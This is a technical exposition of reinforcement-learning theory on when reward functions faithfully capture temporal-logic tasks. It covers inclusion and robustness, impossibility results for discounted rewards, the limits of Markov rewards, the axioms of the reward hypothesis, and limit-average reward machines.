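Requiring the optimal policies to be exactly the acceptable ones would exclude some useful rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states and two actions in each. Three of the four deterministic memoryless policies are acceptable, and the fourth, which takes the second action in both states, is not. No memoryless reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, because if taking the second action in either state alone doesn't lower the return, taking it in both doesn't either. But a reward that is lower for the second action in each state makes only one policy optimal, the one that never takes that action, and that policy is acceptable.

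Inclusion may also be too weak a requirement. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a goal square and a fire square. Describing the task only by its optimal policy omits whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, which the designer surely cares about. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) add in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that training often stops short of an optimal policy, and a reward that ranks all policies correctly is then more likely to give the learner useful guidance.

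This is a good argument for wanting the right ranking, but such a ranking protects the designer less than it seems to. The reward (10, 10, 9.99, 1) ranks the table's four policies correctly, so moving to a policy with higher reward never lowers the satisfaction probability. But a learner that stops 0.01 short of the maximum may have found C, which fails half the time.

It is also hard to make a reward rank policies correctly. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of memoryless policies each can produce. LTL formulas can produce some rankings that neither memoryless rewards with limit averages nor reward machines with discounting can, even if the designer knows the transition probabilities and can tailor the reward to them.

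### When the learner stops just short of the optimum

The reward (10, 8, 9.99, 3) satisfies inclusion, but a policy that earns 99.9% of the maximum can have a satisfaction probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Inclusion concerns only policies that are exactly optimal, and learners rarely find those. Alur and colleagues therefore define a second property. Write Π_opt^ε(M, φ) for the policies whose value is within ε of the best. A translation is *robust* if for every MDP M and every ε > 0 there is some ε′ > 0 such that

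Π_opt^ε′(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt^ε(M, φ)

A translation is robust if, for any loss ε > 0 in satisfaction probability that the designer chooses to allow, there is a tolerance ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of optimal for the reward loses at most ε. A robust translation also satisfies inclusion, because a policy that is exactly optimal for the reward is within every ε′ of optimal. Its satisfaction probability is therefore within every ε of the best possible, so it is optimal for the task.

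In the four-policy world, the reward (10, 8, 9.99, 3) technically meets this condition, since a tolerance of 0.005 leaves only A. If the agent can also mix policies, a tolerance of ε/40 is enough, because moving from A to C lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.4 but the reward by only 0.01. However, such a small tolerance is a problem.

Robustness fails when there are policies that earn arbitrarily close to the maximum reward but all do badly at the task. Suppose the task in the petrol-station world is "never visit the station", with a reward of −1 for each arrival there and γ = 0.9. A policy earns the maximum of 0 exactly when its probability of ever driving to the station is 0, so the reward and the task have the same optimal policies. An agent that waits for n steps, drives to the station once and then stays away earns −0.9ⁿ. For n = 100 this is about −0.00003, but the satisfaction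 probability is 0. For any positive tolerance, a long enough wait brings the agent's reward within that tolerance of the maximum. Having the same optimal policies therefore does not guarantee robustness, though having equal values does, with ε′ = ε.

The tolerance ε′ may depend on the MDP, including its transition probabilities P, so a designer who does not know P may know that some tolerance is good enough without knowing its value.

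### Rewards without an optimal policy

Inclusion holds trivially if no policy is optimal for the reward, because Π_opt(M, φ′) is then empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. Suppose an agent in the petrol-station world gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/n if it first drives at step n, and nothing if it never drives. Waiting one step longer always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. Under the definition, this reward function is therefore faithful to every task in that world, including "never visit the station", even though every policy that earns a high reward violates that task.

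We must therefore require that an optimal policy exists. One always exists for discounted and limit-average rewards in a finite MDP, whether the reward is an ordinary function or a reward machine. But there may be none when the reward depends on an unbounded count, as it does here. Alur and colleagues explicitly require an optimal policy to exist in their theorem on robust reductions.

The definition of robustness does not have the same loophole. As long as the best value is finite, some policies come within ε′ of it, and the definition requires all of these to do well at the task. In the single-payment example, they all end up at the station, so they fail this requirement.

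### The reward comes before the probabilities

The most demanding part of the definition is the order of its quantifiers. A faithful reward requires

there is a reward such that, for every P, inclusion holds

and not merely

for every P, there is a reward such that inclusion holds.

The weaker statement is nearly trivial if rewards may have memory. When P is known, existing algorithms can compute a deterministic, finite-memory policy π* that is optimal for the task. The designer can then build a reward machine that tracks the memory of π* and compares each action with the one π* would take. It gives a reward of 1 per step while all actions have matched, and 0 from the first mismatch on. An agent that copies π* receives 1/(1 − γ) with discounting, or 1 with limit averages, and an agent with any chance of deviating receives less. Every policy that is optimal for the reward therefore behaves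 like π* and is optimal for the task. But this construction requires the designer to solve the task in advance, so the learner only has to copy π*.

Such a reward can fail when the probabilities change. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to the dock with probability 0.9 and the right corridor with probability 0.2, and both otherwise lead into a pit. The optimal policy is to go left, so the designer rewards going left. If the two probabilities are swapped, going left still maximizes this reward, but the robot now fails 80% of the time. With a reward machine that gives 1 at every step after docking, evaluated by limit average, the optimal policy takes the better corridor in both cases.

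Some tasks need a reward with memory. Memoryless rewards with limit averages fail for the task of visiting the petrol station exactly once, and Le and colleagues point out that they fail even if the designer knows P. An agent that visits once and then waits forever has the same limit average as one that waits from the start, because both averages equal the reward for one step of waiting, but only the first agent does the task.

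The designer may still use everything the learner knows from the start, so the reward can be specific to a given building or road network. But the designer may not use any information about P, including which transitions have probability 0.

Abel and colleagues instead ask whether a reward "realizes" a task in one given environment. Their algorithms take the transition probabilities P as input and, in polynomial time, either find a memoryless reward that does so or report that none exists. A reward found this way may fail when P changes, so it need not be faithful. But if no memoryless reward works for the given P, none is faithful, because a faithful reward must work for every P.

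Requiring a reward to work for every P is strict, because a single contrived environment can disqualify a reward that would work in every environment its designer will ever encounter. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods without the full guarantee do well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Still, a designer who relies on such structure has to state what it is, and the strict definition makes clear when a guarantee depends on it.

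### Changing the environment as well as the reward

A translation changes only what the agent maximises, not the environment. Alur and colleagues also allow changes to the environment, provided that someone with only a simulator of the original can simulate the altered one. They call this a *step-wise sampling-based reduction*.

Let M̄ be the altered MDP, with states S̄ and actions Ā. Each altered state s̄ contains an original state, written β(s̄). The reduction also supplies functions q₁ and q₂, which govern how the altered state changes, and α, which gives a probability distribution over original actions. All of these are fixed without knowledge of P. When the agent takes action ā in state s̄, the new simulator does the following.

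1. It adds up q₁(s̄, ā, s̄′) over all s̄′ to get a probability p.
2. With probability p, it leaves the original environment alone and moves to an altered state s̄′, chosen with probability q₁(s̄, ā, s̄′)/p. The stored original state stays the same.
3. Otherwise, it draws an original action a from α(s̄, ā), calls the original function *step(a)* and receives the next original state s′. It then chooses among the altered states that contain s′, each with probability q₂(s̄, ā, a, s̄′)/(1 − p).

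The transition probabilities of the altered environment are therefore

P̄(s̄, ā, s̄′) = q₁(s̄, ā, s̄′) + E[ q₂(s̄, ā, a, s̄′) · P(β(s̄), a, β(s̄′)) ]

where the expected value is over the action a drawn from α(s̄, ā). The unknown P appears in this formula, but the simulator never has to evaluate it, since calling *step(a)* produces samples with the right probabilities. For the probabilities to sum to 1, the values of q₂ over all the altered states that contain a given s′ must add up to 1 − p.

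"Step-wise" means the original environment takes at most one step for each step of the altered one. Alur and colleagues also describe a variant in which the simulator may reset the original environment during a run.

The learner ends up with a policy for M̄, which the designer cannot use directly because it refers to altered states and actions. The reduction therefore includes a map f that turns each policy for M̄ into a policy for the original environment M. This map may not depend on P either. The reduction is *optimality-preserving* if

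f(Π_opt(M̄, φ′)) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ)

and robust if, for every M and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 with

f(Π_opt^ε′(M̄, φ′)) ⊆ Π_opt^ε(M, φ)

A specification translation is the special case in which M̄ is M and f changes nothing.

The familiar construction that runs a reward machine beside the environment is a simple example, with β(s, u) = s. The original environment moves at every step, so q₁ is always 0, and α passes on the agent's action. After the environment moves to s′, q₂ is 1 for the pair with the correct next machine state and 0 for the others. The map f returns a policy that updates the machine state and acts as the learned policy would at the current pair. Since every policy keeps its value, the reduction preserves optimality.

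A second example from the same paper makes real use of q₁. Suppose that the discount factor depends on the state, and is 0.6 in state s and 0.9 everywhere else. The altered environment uses 0.9 throughout, but at each step from s it has a probability of 1/3 of switching off, after which no reward ever arrives. A future reward then counts for 0.9 · 2/3 = 0.6 of its value, as it should. The immediate reward in s also arrives only two times in three, so the reduction multiplies it by 1.5. To carry a policy back, f discards the instructions for what to do after switching off. (Alur and colleagues use a single switched-off state, but since step 2 may not change the stored original state, the construction strictly needs one for each original state.)

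These reductions cannot amplify small differences between environments. If the transition probabilities of two environments differ by at most δ, those of the altered environments also differ by at most δ, because q₂ is never larger than 1. This limit matters for discounted rewards, which cannot be faithful to every task if the environment stays fixed.

### Guarantees with an unknown threshold

Many published schemes have a parameter, such as a discount factor, and come with a different form of guarantee. Hahn and colleagues proved one in 2018, and *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) gives another. The 2020 guarantee is that there is a threshold ζ₀ < 1 such that, for every parameter value ζ with ζ₀ ≤ ζ < 1, a policy that maximises the reward is optimal for the task. The threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities P, so the result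 guarantees that some parameter setting works for each P, but not that a single setting works for every P.

Researchers still call such schemes "faithful", as in Hahn and co-authors' 2020 paper, *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*. Alur and colleagues describe the 2020 scheme's guarantee as similar to that of the 2018 scheme. They conclude that the known transformations from LTL to rewards did not strictly preserve optimality, since the transformations relied on information that a learner lacks.

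The difference is easy to miss because authors often state both kinds of guarantee in the same words. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which presents a software tool with several built-in reward schemes, says that, for all but one of them, maximising the expected return also maximises the probability of success. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) introduces its guarantee for discounted rewards in nearly the same way. A designer should therefore check whether the scheme has a parameter, and whether setting it correctly requires knowing P.

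## Why can discounted rewards not be faithful to every task?

Discounting makes early success worth more than late success, while the satisfaction probability does not depend on delay. For a task like reaching a goal, a designer who knows the transition probabilities P can make this difference harmless by choosing a discount factor close enough to 1. But a faithful reward has to work for every P, and no discounted reward does, even for reaching a goal. Even when P is known, a discounted reward without memory cannot match some preferences between policies.

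### A risky action and a slow one

Suppose a robot has to reach its dock and has two actions. The risky action gets it there immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks the robot permanently. The slow action succeeds with probability 0.05 on each attempt, and the robot can repeat it indefinitely. Always choosing the slow action therefore gets the robot to the dock with probability 1, so it is the better policy for the task.

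Now let the reward be 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.9. The risky action is worth 0.8. If each slow attempt succeeds with probability q, repeating the slow action is worth

q + γ(1 − q)q + γ²(1 − q)²q + … = q / (1 − γ(1 − q))

For q = 0.05 this is about 0.34, so a robot that maximises the reward gambles and breaks one time in five.

The slow action earns more than the risky one only if

γ > (0.8 − q) / (0.8 · (1 − q))

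The right side is about 0.987 for q = 0.05 and about 0.99975 for q = 0.001. It approaches 1 as q approaches 0, so for every discount factor below 1, some q makes the robot gamble.

A larger reward for docking doesn't help, because it multiplies both values by the same number. The designer could instead give the robot a small reward for each slow attempt. To make the slow action better for every q above 0, however small, these rewards alone would have to be worth at least as much as the gamble. But then the robot would have no reason to gamble even when q is 0 and the slow action never succeeds.

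### The impossibility theorem

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards and discount factor avoids this dilemma. Their environment has four states: a start, a goal, a waiting room and a dead end. The agent has a real choice only at the start.

- Action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p₁ and to the dead end otherwise.
- Action a₂ leads to the waiting room. At each step there, the agent stays with probability p₃ and otherwise moves to the goal.
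- The agent never leaves the goal or the dead end.

Suppose the designer has already picked a reward and a discount factor γ, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. The proof constructs transition probabilities for which this reward is not faithful to the task.

1. Set p₁ and p₃ to 1. Then a₁ leads straight to the goal, and a₂ leaves the agent waiting for ever. Let W be the discounted reward of the run through a₁ and L that of the run through a₂. Only a₁ does the task, so a faithful reward must make W larger than L. Let ε be the difference.
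2. Choose a number of steps t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at most ε/2. All the rewards after step t are then worth at most ε/2 together. An agent that takes a₂ and waits for at least t steps earns at most L + ε/2, whatever happens to it later.
3. Lower p₃ to just below 1. The agent in the waiting room now reaches the goal with probability 1, but it almost always waits for more than t steps first. If p₃ is close enough to 1, the rare shorter waits add at most ε/8 to the expected reward, so a₂ is worth at most L + 5ε/8.
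4. Lower p₁ to just below 1, keeping p₁ · W at or above L + 3ε/4.

Now a₁ earns more than a₂ by at least ε/8. But a₁ reaches the goal with probability p₁ < 1, while a₂ reaches it with probability 1. So the policy that is optimal for the reward is not optimal for the task.

With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, W is 1 and L is 0. This reward is not faithful to the task when p₁ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.9996. Action a₁ is then worth 0.8, while a₂, which never fails, is worth only about 0.0036 because it keeps the agent waiting for 2,500 steps on average.

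The designer may tailor both the reward and γ to these four states, and only has to commit before learning p₁ and p₃.

### Why memory doesn't help

The theorem also applies to reward machines with more states and to rewards that depend on the entire history. After t steps in the waiting room, an agent that will leave at step t + 1 has the same history as one that will stay forever, so under any reward based on the past, both have received the same rewards. When t is large, the rewards they receive after their histories differ are discounted so heavily that they barely affect the return.

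The proof requires bounded rewards. Suppose a reward function gives γ⁻ⁿ for reaching the goal at step n. This cancels the discount, so every run that reaches the goal has a total discounted reward of exactly 1, and the expected total equals the satisfaction probability. This reward function is faithful, but the discount has no effect, and with γ = 0.9 the reward for reaching the goal at step 2,500 would have 115 digits. No reward machine can produce these rewards, because it has finitely many states and therefore a largest reward.

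With bounded rewards, discounted values change gradually as the transition probabilities change, but satisfaction probabilities can jump. Lowering p₃ from 1 to 0.9996 raises the chance that a₂ succeeds from 0 to 1, but raises the discounted reward by only 0.0036. Limit averages can also jump, which lets the two-state reward machine for reaching a goal match the satisfaction probability exactly.

### The same argument for safety

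Alur and colleagues remark that the proof is easy to adapt to safety. One way is to keep the four states but make the old goal unsafe and the other three safe. When p₁ and p₃ are 1, a₁ leads directly to the unsafe state and a₂ keeps the agent safe forever, so a₂ must yield a higher discounted return under a faithful reward.

If both probabilities are slightly lower, an agent that takes a₂ still enters the danger zone with probability 1, but so late that its discounted reward hardly changes. An agent that takes a₁ now has a small chance of ending up in the old dead end, where it is safe forever. So a₁ is better for the task, but a₂ still gets more reward. With a penalty of 1 for entering the danger zone and the same numbers as before, a₁ has a discounted reward of −0.8 and keeps the agent safe 20% of the time, while a₂ has a discounted reward of −0.0036 and never keeps it safe.

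This failure is less troubling than the robot's gamble. Many designers would accept an average of 2,500 safe steps instead of a one-in-five chance of permanent safety, and they would have reason to doubt that "never enter the danger zone" was the right task. In the robot's case, the discounted reward favors a faster but less reliable policy, even though speed isn't part of the task.

### Altering the environment as well

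The designer might hope to do better by altering the environment as well as the reward, using a step-wise sampling-based reduction. Alur and colleagues prove that this cannot give a robust reduction from safety to discounted rewards. In their example, the agent starts in a safe state with two actions:

- a₁ keeps the agent where it is with probability 1 − δ and otherwise leads to danger.
- a₂ leads to danger with probability 1 − δ and otherwise to a state that is safe for ever.

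If δ is 0, the agent should always take a₁, because a₂ is certain to lead to danger. If δ is even slightly above 0, repeating a₁ eventually leads to danger with probability 1, so the agent should take a₂ at once, which keeps it safe with probability δ. No policy is optimal in both cases.

The reduction is not allowed to use δ, so it must produce the same altered states and the same reward in both cases. The altered transition probabilities then differ by at most δ. When δ is tiny, a policy that is optimal for the discounted reward in one altered environment is nearly optimal in the other. A robust reduction would therefore have to translate that policy into one that does well in both original environments.

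For discounted rewards, an extension of this argument rules out even reductions that only preserve optimal policies. The altered environment has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so at least one is optimal for infinitely many values of δ that approach 0. Discounted values change continuously with δ, so that policy is also optimal when δ is 0. Its translation would then have to be optimal for the task both when δ is 0 and when it is not, but no policy can be.

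### Preferences that no memoryless reward matches

When the designer knows P, a reward machine can reward the agent for copying an optimal policy, so some discounted reward with memory is faithful. The remaining questions are what rewards without memory, called *Markov rewards*, can do, and whether they can capture more of a designer's preferences than a single optimal policy.

Abel and colleagues consider three ways of stating a task in a known environment:

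- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must be optimal for the reward, and every other policy must earn strictly less.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some or all of the policies, and the reward must rank them in the same way.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks sequences of N steps. An example is wanting the agent to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal in under twenty.

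The policies here are deterministic and memoryless. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues find an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward captures.

Their main example has two states with two actions in each, and the agent should take different actions in the two states. Picture two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Pressing either button takes the agent to the other room, and it starts in room 1. If the agent's chosen button pays x in room 1 and y in room 2, its discounted reward is

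x + γy + γ²x + γ³y + … = (x + γy) / (1 − γ²)

The acceptable policies are (red, blue) and (blue, red). Between them, these two policies use each button in each room exactly once, and so do the unacceptable policies (red, red) and (blue, blue). Therefore, whatever the buttons pay,

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

The two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. The same calculation over two steps rules out a faithful reward for the version with trajectories. The grid-world task "always move in the same direction" fails for a similar reason, since a Markov reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes switching between them optimal.

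These examples do not rule out faithfulness in the sense of inclusion. A reward for pressing red in room 1 and blue in room 2 makes only (red, blue) optimal, and that policy is acceptable. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a designer can always make a single deterministic memoryless policy the only optimal one by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others.

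Tasks that require randomness are harder to capture with a reward. Suppose the agent should play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The expected reward of a random choice is the average of the rewards for the three moves, so if the random policy is optimal, "always rock" is optimal too. No reward is faithful to this task in any sense, even if it depends on the history.

### Finding a Markov reward or showing that none exists

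Abel and colleagues turn the search for a reward into a linear program, which is a set of linear constraints with a linear quantity to maximise. For each policy, let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a) · ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. The designer can compute ρ from P, so the value is a linear function of the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure has three steps.

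1. Compute ρ for every acceptable policy, and for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these unacceptable neighbours the *fringe*.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values, and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least ε.
3. Find the rewards, within fixed limits, that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, these rewards capture the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

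Checking the fringe is enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, such a path from an acceptable policy would have to pass through the fringe, where values are lower. The path never lowers the value, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A path to it from any unacceptable policy also goes through the fringe, so that policy earns no more than some fringe policy.

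In the button example, the fringe consists of (red, red) and (blue, blue). If both acceptable policies have value V, the values of the two fringe policies add up to 2V. But each fringe policy's value must be at most V − ε, so their sum cannot exceed 2V − 2ε. This means ε cannot be positive, and the procedure correctly reports that no suitable reward exists.

The procedure takes polynomial time in the size of its input. (Abel and colleagues say the fringe has at most |A| policies for each acceptable one. The correct limit also includes a factor of |S|, but the time is still polynomial.) But the input can be huge, because an environment with only 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic memoryless policies. The problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards have to come from a fixed finite list of values, such as 0 and 1.

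To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike, which is consistent with the button example. Because the tasks were randomly generated, the results are weak evidence of how often a designer's actual task would fail.

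The procedure can also combine the constraints from several known environments to search for one reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them. A faithful reward has to work for infinitely many choices of P, so finding one is a much harder version of this problem.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

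Skalse and Abate study three kinds of task that designers plausibly care about and ask when a Markov reward can rank all policies in the order the task specifies.

Suppose the designer has k rewards and ranks policies by some rule that combines each policy's discounted values under those rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the k rewards does. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

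For example, a hospital robot makes one delivery per step, to ward A or ward B. The designer wants the worse-served ward to do as well as possible. With γ = 0.9, the deliveries have a total discounted value of 10, so the best result is 5 for each ward, which the robot achieves in expectation by tossing a fair coin at every step. If a Markov reward is higher for one ward, the robot never visits the other. If the reward is equal for both, every policy is optimal, including always visiting A. So in this case no Markov reward satisfies even inclusion.

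Except in degenerate cases, the same theorem rules out giving some rewards strict priority over others, counting how many rewards reach a threshold, and maximising one reward while keeping another at or above a minimum.

**Risk.** Many people would take a sure reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The sure reward then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble scores (√11)/2 ≈ 1.66.

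Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can incorporate such a function. If two Markov rewards with the same γ of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable infinite runs the same way, one reward's discounted total is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's. Changing the reward while keeping this ranking can therefore shift and rescale the totals, but it cannot apply a nonlinear concave function to them.

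This argument depends on considering every conceivable run, but most of these runs may be impossible in a given environment. If the environment is a tree, so that each state determines the whole history, a Markov reward can apply any function to the total. But building that reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward may fail in another environment.

Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it concerns what the agent *could* do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires a way back to exist, even if the agent never uses it. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task, here by penalising entry into every state from which the agent cannot return. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward ranks policies correctly in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on the transition function P.

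A goal is behind a door that opens from both sides in one building and locks behind the agent in another. A policy of walking through the door and staying at the goal produces the same run in both buildings, but the instruction ranks this policy above staying outside in the first building and below staying outside in the second. A reward that depends only on the run cannot produce both rankings, however much memory it has. LTL cannot express the instruction either, because whether a run satisfies an LTL formula also depends only on the run. The designer could reward the agent for actually coming back, but that is a different task.

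These results are about rewards, and other learning methods may still solve the tasks. Researchers have built learning algorithms for several of the multi-objective and risk-sensitive problems. For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch, but do not implement, an algorithm in which the agent separately estimates how well it could return from each state and receives a reward that depends on that estimate.

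### The reward hypothesis

These limits seem to contradict Richard Sutton's well-known *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, stated without reference to any environment. One policy is better than another if the designer prefers the distribution of histories the first policy produces at every length from some point onward. Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

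- **Completeness**: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity**: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence**: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity**: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
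- **Temporal γ-indifference**: putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

If u is the designer's utility and t·A means "t, followed by A", the last axiom amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount function γ with

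u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every transition t and history h, such that the designer always prefers the higher expected utility. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

The result is compatible with the theorem of Alur and colleagues because the discount γ(t) may differ between transitions and may equal 1. For reaching a goal, set r(t) = 1 and γ(t) = 0 when t reaches the goal, and r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 1 otherwise. Then u(h) is 1 if the history includes the goal and 0 otherwise. "Reach the goal" therefore satisfies every axiom, and discounted rewards fail at it only because their discount factor must stay below 1. "Visit a place infinitely often" has no such utility, since no finite history determines whether the agent has succeeded.

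### Which axioms the counterexamples break

For the other counterexamples, the axioms help to show what a designer would have to give up, or add, to make a reward work.

| What the designer wants | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Different buttons in the two rooms | Temporal γ-indifference |
| A particular action in a state the agent never reaches | The assumption that only histories matter |
| The worse-served ward to do as well as possible | Independence |
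| Strict priority for one reward over another | Continuity |
| One reward maximised within a budget for another | Independence and continuity |
| The square root of the total reward | Temporal γ-indifference |
| A high average with a penalty for variance | Independence and temporal γ-indifference |
| The ability to return to the start | The assumption that goals make no reference to the environment |

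In the button example, the designer prefers blue to red in room 2 if the agent pressed red in room 1, and red to blue if it pressed blue. But γ(t) is never negative, so an earlier step can weaken a later preference but not reverse it. The problem disappears if the agent's state includes the last button it pressed.

The unreachable state comes from another example by Abel and colleagues, in which the only acceptable policy takes a certain action in the second state but never reaches that state because of its action in the first. Another policy that differs only in its action in the second state produces the same histories, so no reward can separate the two, and it is hard to see why a designer would need to distinguish them.

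Preferences that respect a budget can violate independence and still seem reasonable. Suppose a courier should make as many deliveries as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A makes one delivery with 10 units, and plan B makes three with 11. The designer prefers A because B is over budget. Now suppose a fair coin decides between each plan and a third plan, which makes no deliveries and uses 9 units. The mixture with A averages half a delivery, and the mixture with B averages one and a half deliveries using exactly 10 units. Both are within budget, so the designer prefers the mixture with B.

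The square root satisfies the first four axioms, because the designer still maximises an expected utility. It violates the fifth because earlier rewards scale later differences in utility unevenly. Suppose totals are undiscounted. If the agent has earned nothing, going from 0 to 5 and going from 5 to 20 each add √5 to utility. If it has already earned 5, the same two improvements add about 0.93 and 1.84, so no single factor γ(t) fits both. The exponential utility 1 − e⁻ᴳ, where G is an undiscounted total of non-negative rewards, satisfies the fifth axiom. Earning r first multiplies every later difference by e⁻ʳ, which can serve as γ(t). Skalse and Abate also exclude exponential utilities, but only because they keep the discount factor fixed.

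Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of variance penalties to temporal γ-indifference. In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. This requires memory, which they supply by enlarging the state. But variance penalties also violate independence. If the designer subtracts three times the variance from the expected total, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a sure 0. No reward can therefore reproduce the whole preference, even with the memory that can make the right policy optimal in this example.

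*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and that designers should ask whether this is appropriate. Completeness, for instance, rules out values that a designer considers impossible to compare. I think strict priorities matter more for safety, since a designer may well want even a small increase in the risk to a person to outweigh any number of fast deliveries. Strict priorities violate continuity. In 1953, Melvin Hausner showed that dropping this axiom leads to utilities with several components, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic theory of MDPs with strict priorities.

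### Comparing ways to state objectives

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence and the preference between policies that it produces to the sentence's meaning. On this view, two different rewards can mean the same thing, and some meanings have no sentence in a given language. Their survey rates average, risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic objectives as more expressive than Markov rewards. (It also states Abel and colleagues' result too strongly, as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward captures. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample.)

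Subramani and colleagues find that many formalisms can each express something the others cannot. Discounted rewards, even with a reward machine, can rank policies only by values that change continuously with the policy. In the petrol-station world, the task "visit the station infinitely often" ranks all memoryless policies that ever drive as equal, and above the one that never does. Values that give this ranking must jump as soon as the probability of driving rises above zero. LTL allows such jumps, and so do limit averages in some environments.

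LTL has the opposite weakness. An LTL formula gives each run only 1 or 0, so in a deterministic environment it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies as "good", "better" and "best". Limit averages can, but unlike LTL and discounted rewards, they cannot distinguish policies that differ only in their first steps. Subramani and colleagues therefore treat neither limit averages nor Markov rewards as more expressive than the other. Some formalisms can express everything the others can, but they suspect that no current method can optimise these in general.

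## How can average rewards with memory be faithful to every ω-regular task?

A finite delay does not change a limit average, so a slow but certain route to the goal no longer scores lower than a quick but risky one. For reaching a goal and for staying safe, this is enough to make the average reward equal the probability of satisfying the task. Tasks such as visiting a place infinitely often are harder, and Alur and colleagues left open whether limit averages can be faithful to all of them. Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that they can, as long as the reward may depend on the past and on the environment's states and actions.

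### Reaching a goal and staying safe

Alur and colleagues use a two-state reward machine for each of these two tasks. One gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has reached the goal, and the other gives 1 per step for as long as the agent has stayed safe. If the agent reaches the goal at step T, its average reward over the first t steps is about (t − T)/t, which approaches 1 as t grows, however large T is.

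In the four-state environment where discounted rewards fail, action a₁ reaches the goal at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails, while a₂ always reaches it but takes 2,500 steps on average. Under a₂, the expected average reward is about 0.75 after 10,000 steps and 0.9975 after a million. Its limit is 1, compared with 0.8 under a₁. So a₂ has the higher value, as it should, even though its average is lower than a₁'s for about the first 12,400 steps.

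An agent that crashes after a million steps of safe driving fails the task of staying safe, just like one that crashes immediately, and under the machine for this task both have a limit average of 0.

Both machines read only labels, so the designer can write them down without knowing anything about the environment. Alur and colleagues call such a machine an *abstract reward machine*. The machine that counts visits to the petrol station is another example. The same method, giving 1 per step in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, works for any task whose automaton, on every run, eventually stays in accepting states or eventually stays out of them. But for "visit a place infinitely often", the automaton may keep switching between accepting and other states forever, and the average then depends on how often the agent visits the place.

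### Why the reward needs memory

In the petrol-station world, no memoryless limit-average reward is faithful to the task of visiting the station exactly once, since an agent that only ever waits earns the same average as one that visits once and then waits. The failure might be specific to tasks like this one, which depends on a single early visit, because a finite beginning doesn't affect a limit average. Le and colleagues therefore give a second example, in which adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a run succeeds. The task is to see a label c infinitely often. Action a leads with probability p₁ to a state where the agent sees c at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b leaves the agent at the start with probability p₂, and otherwise sends it on a short detour where it sees c once before returning.

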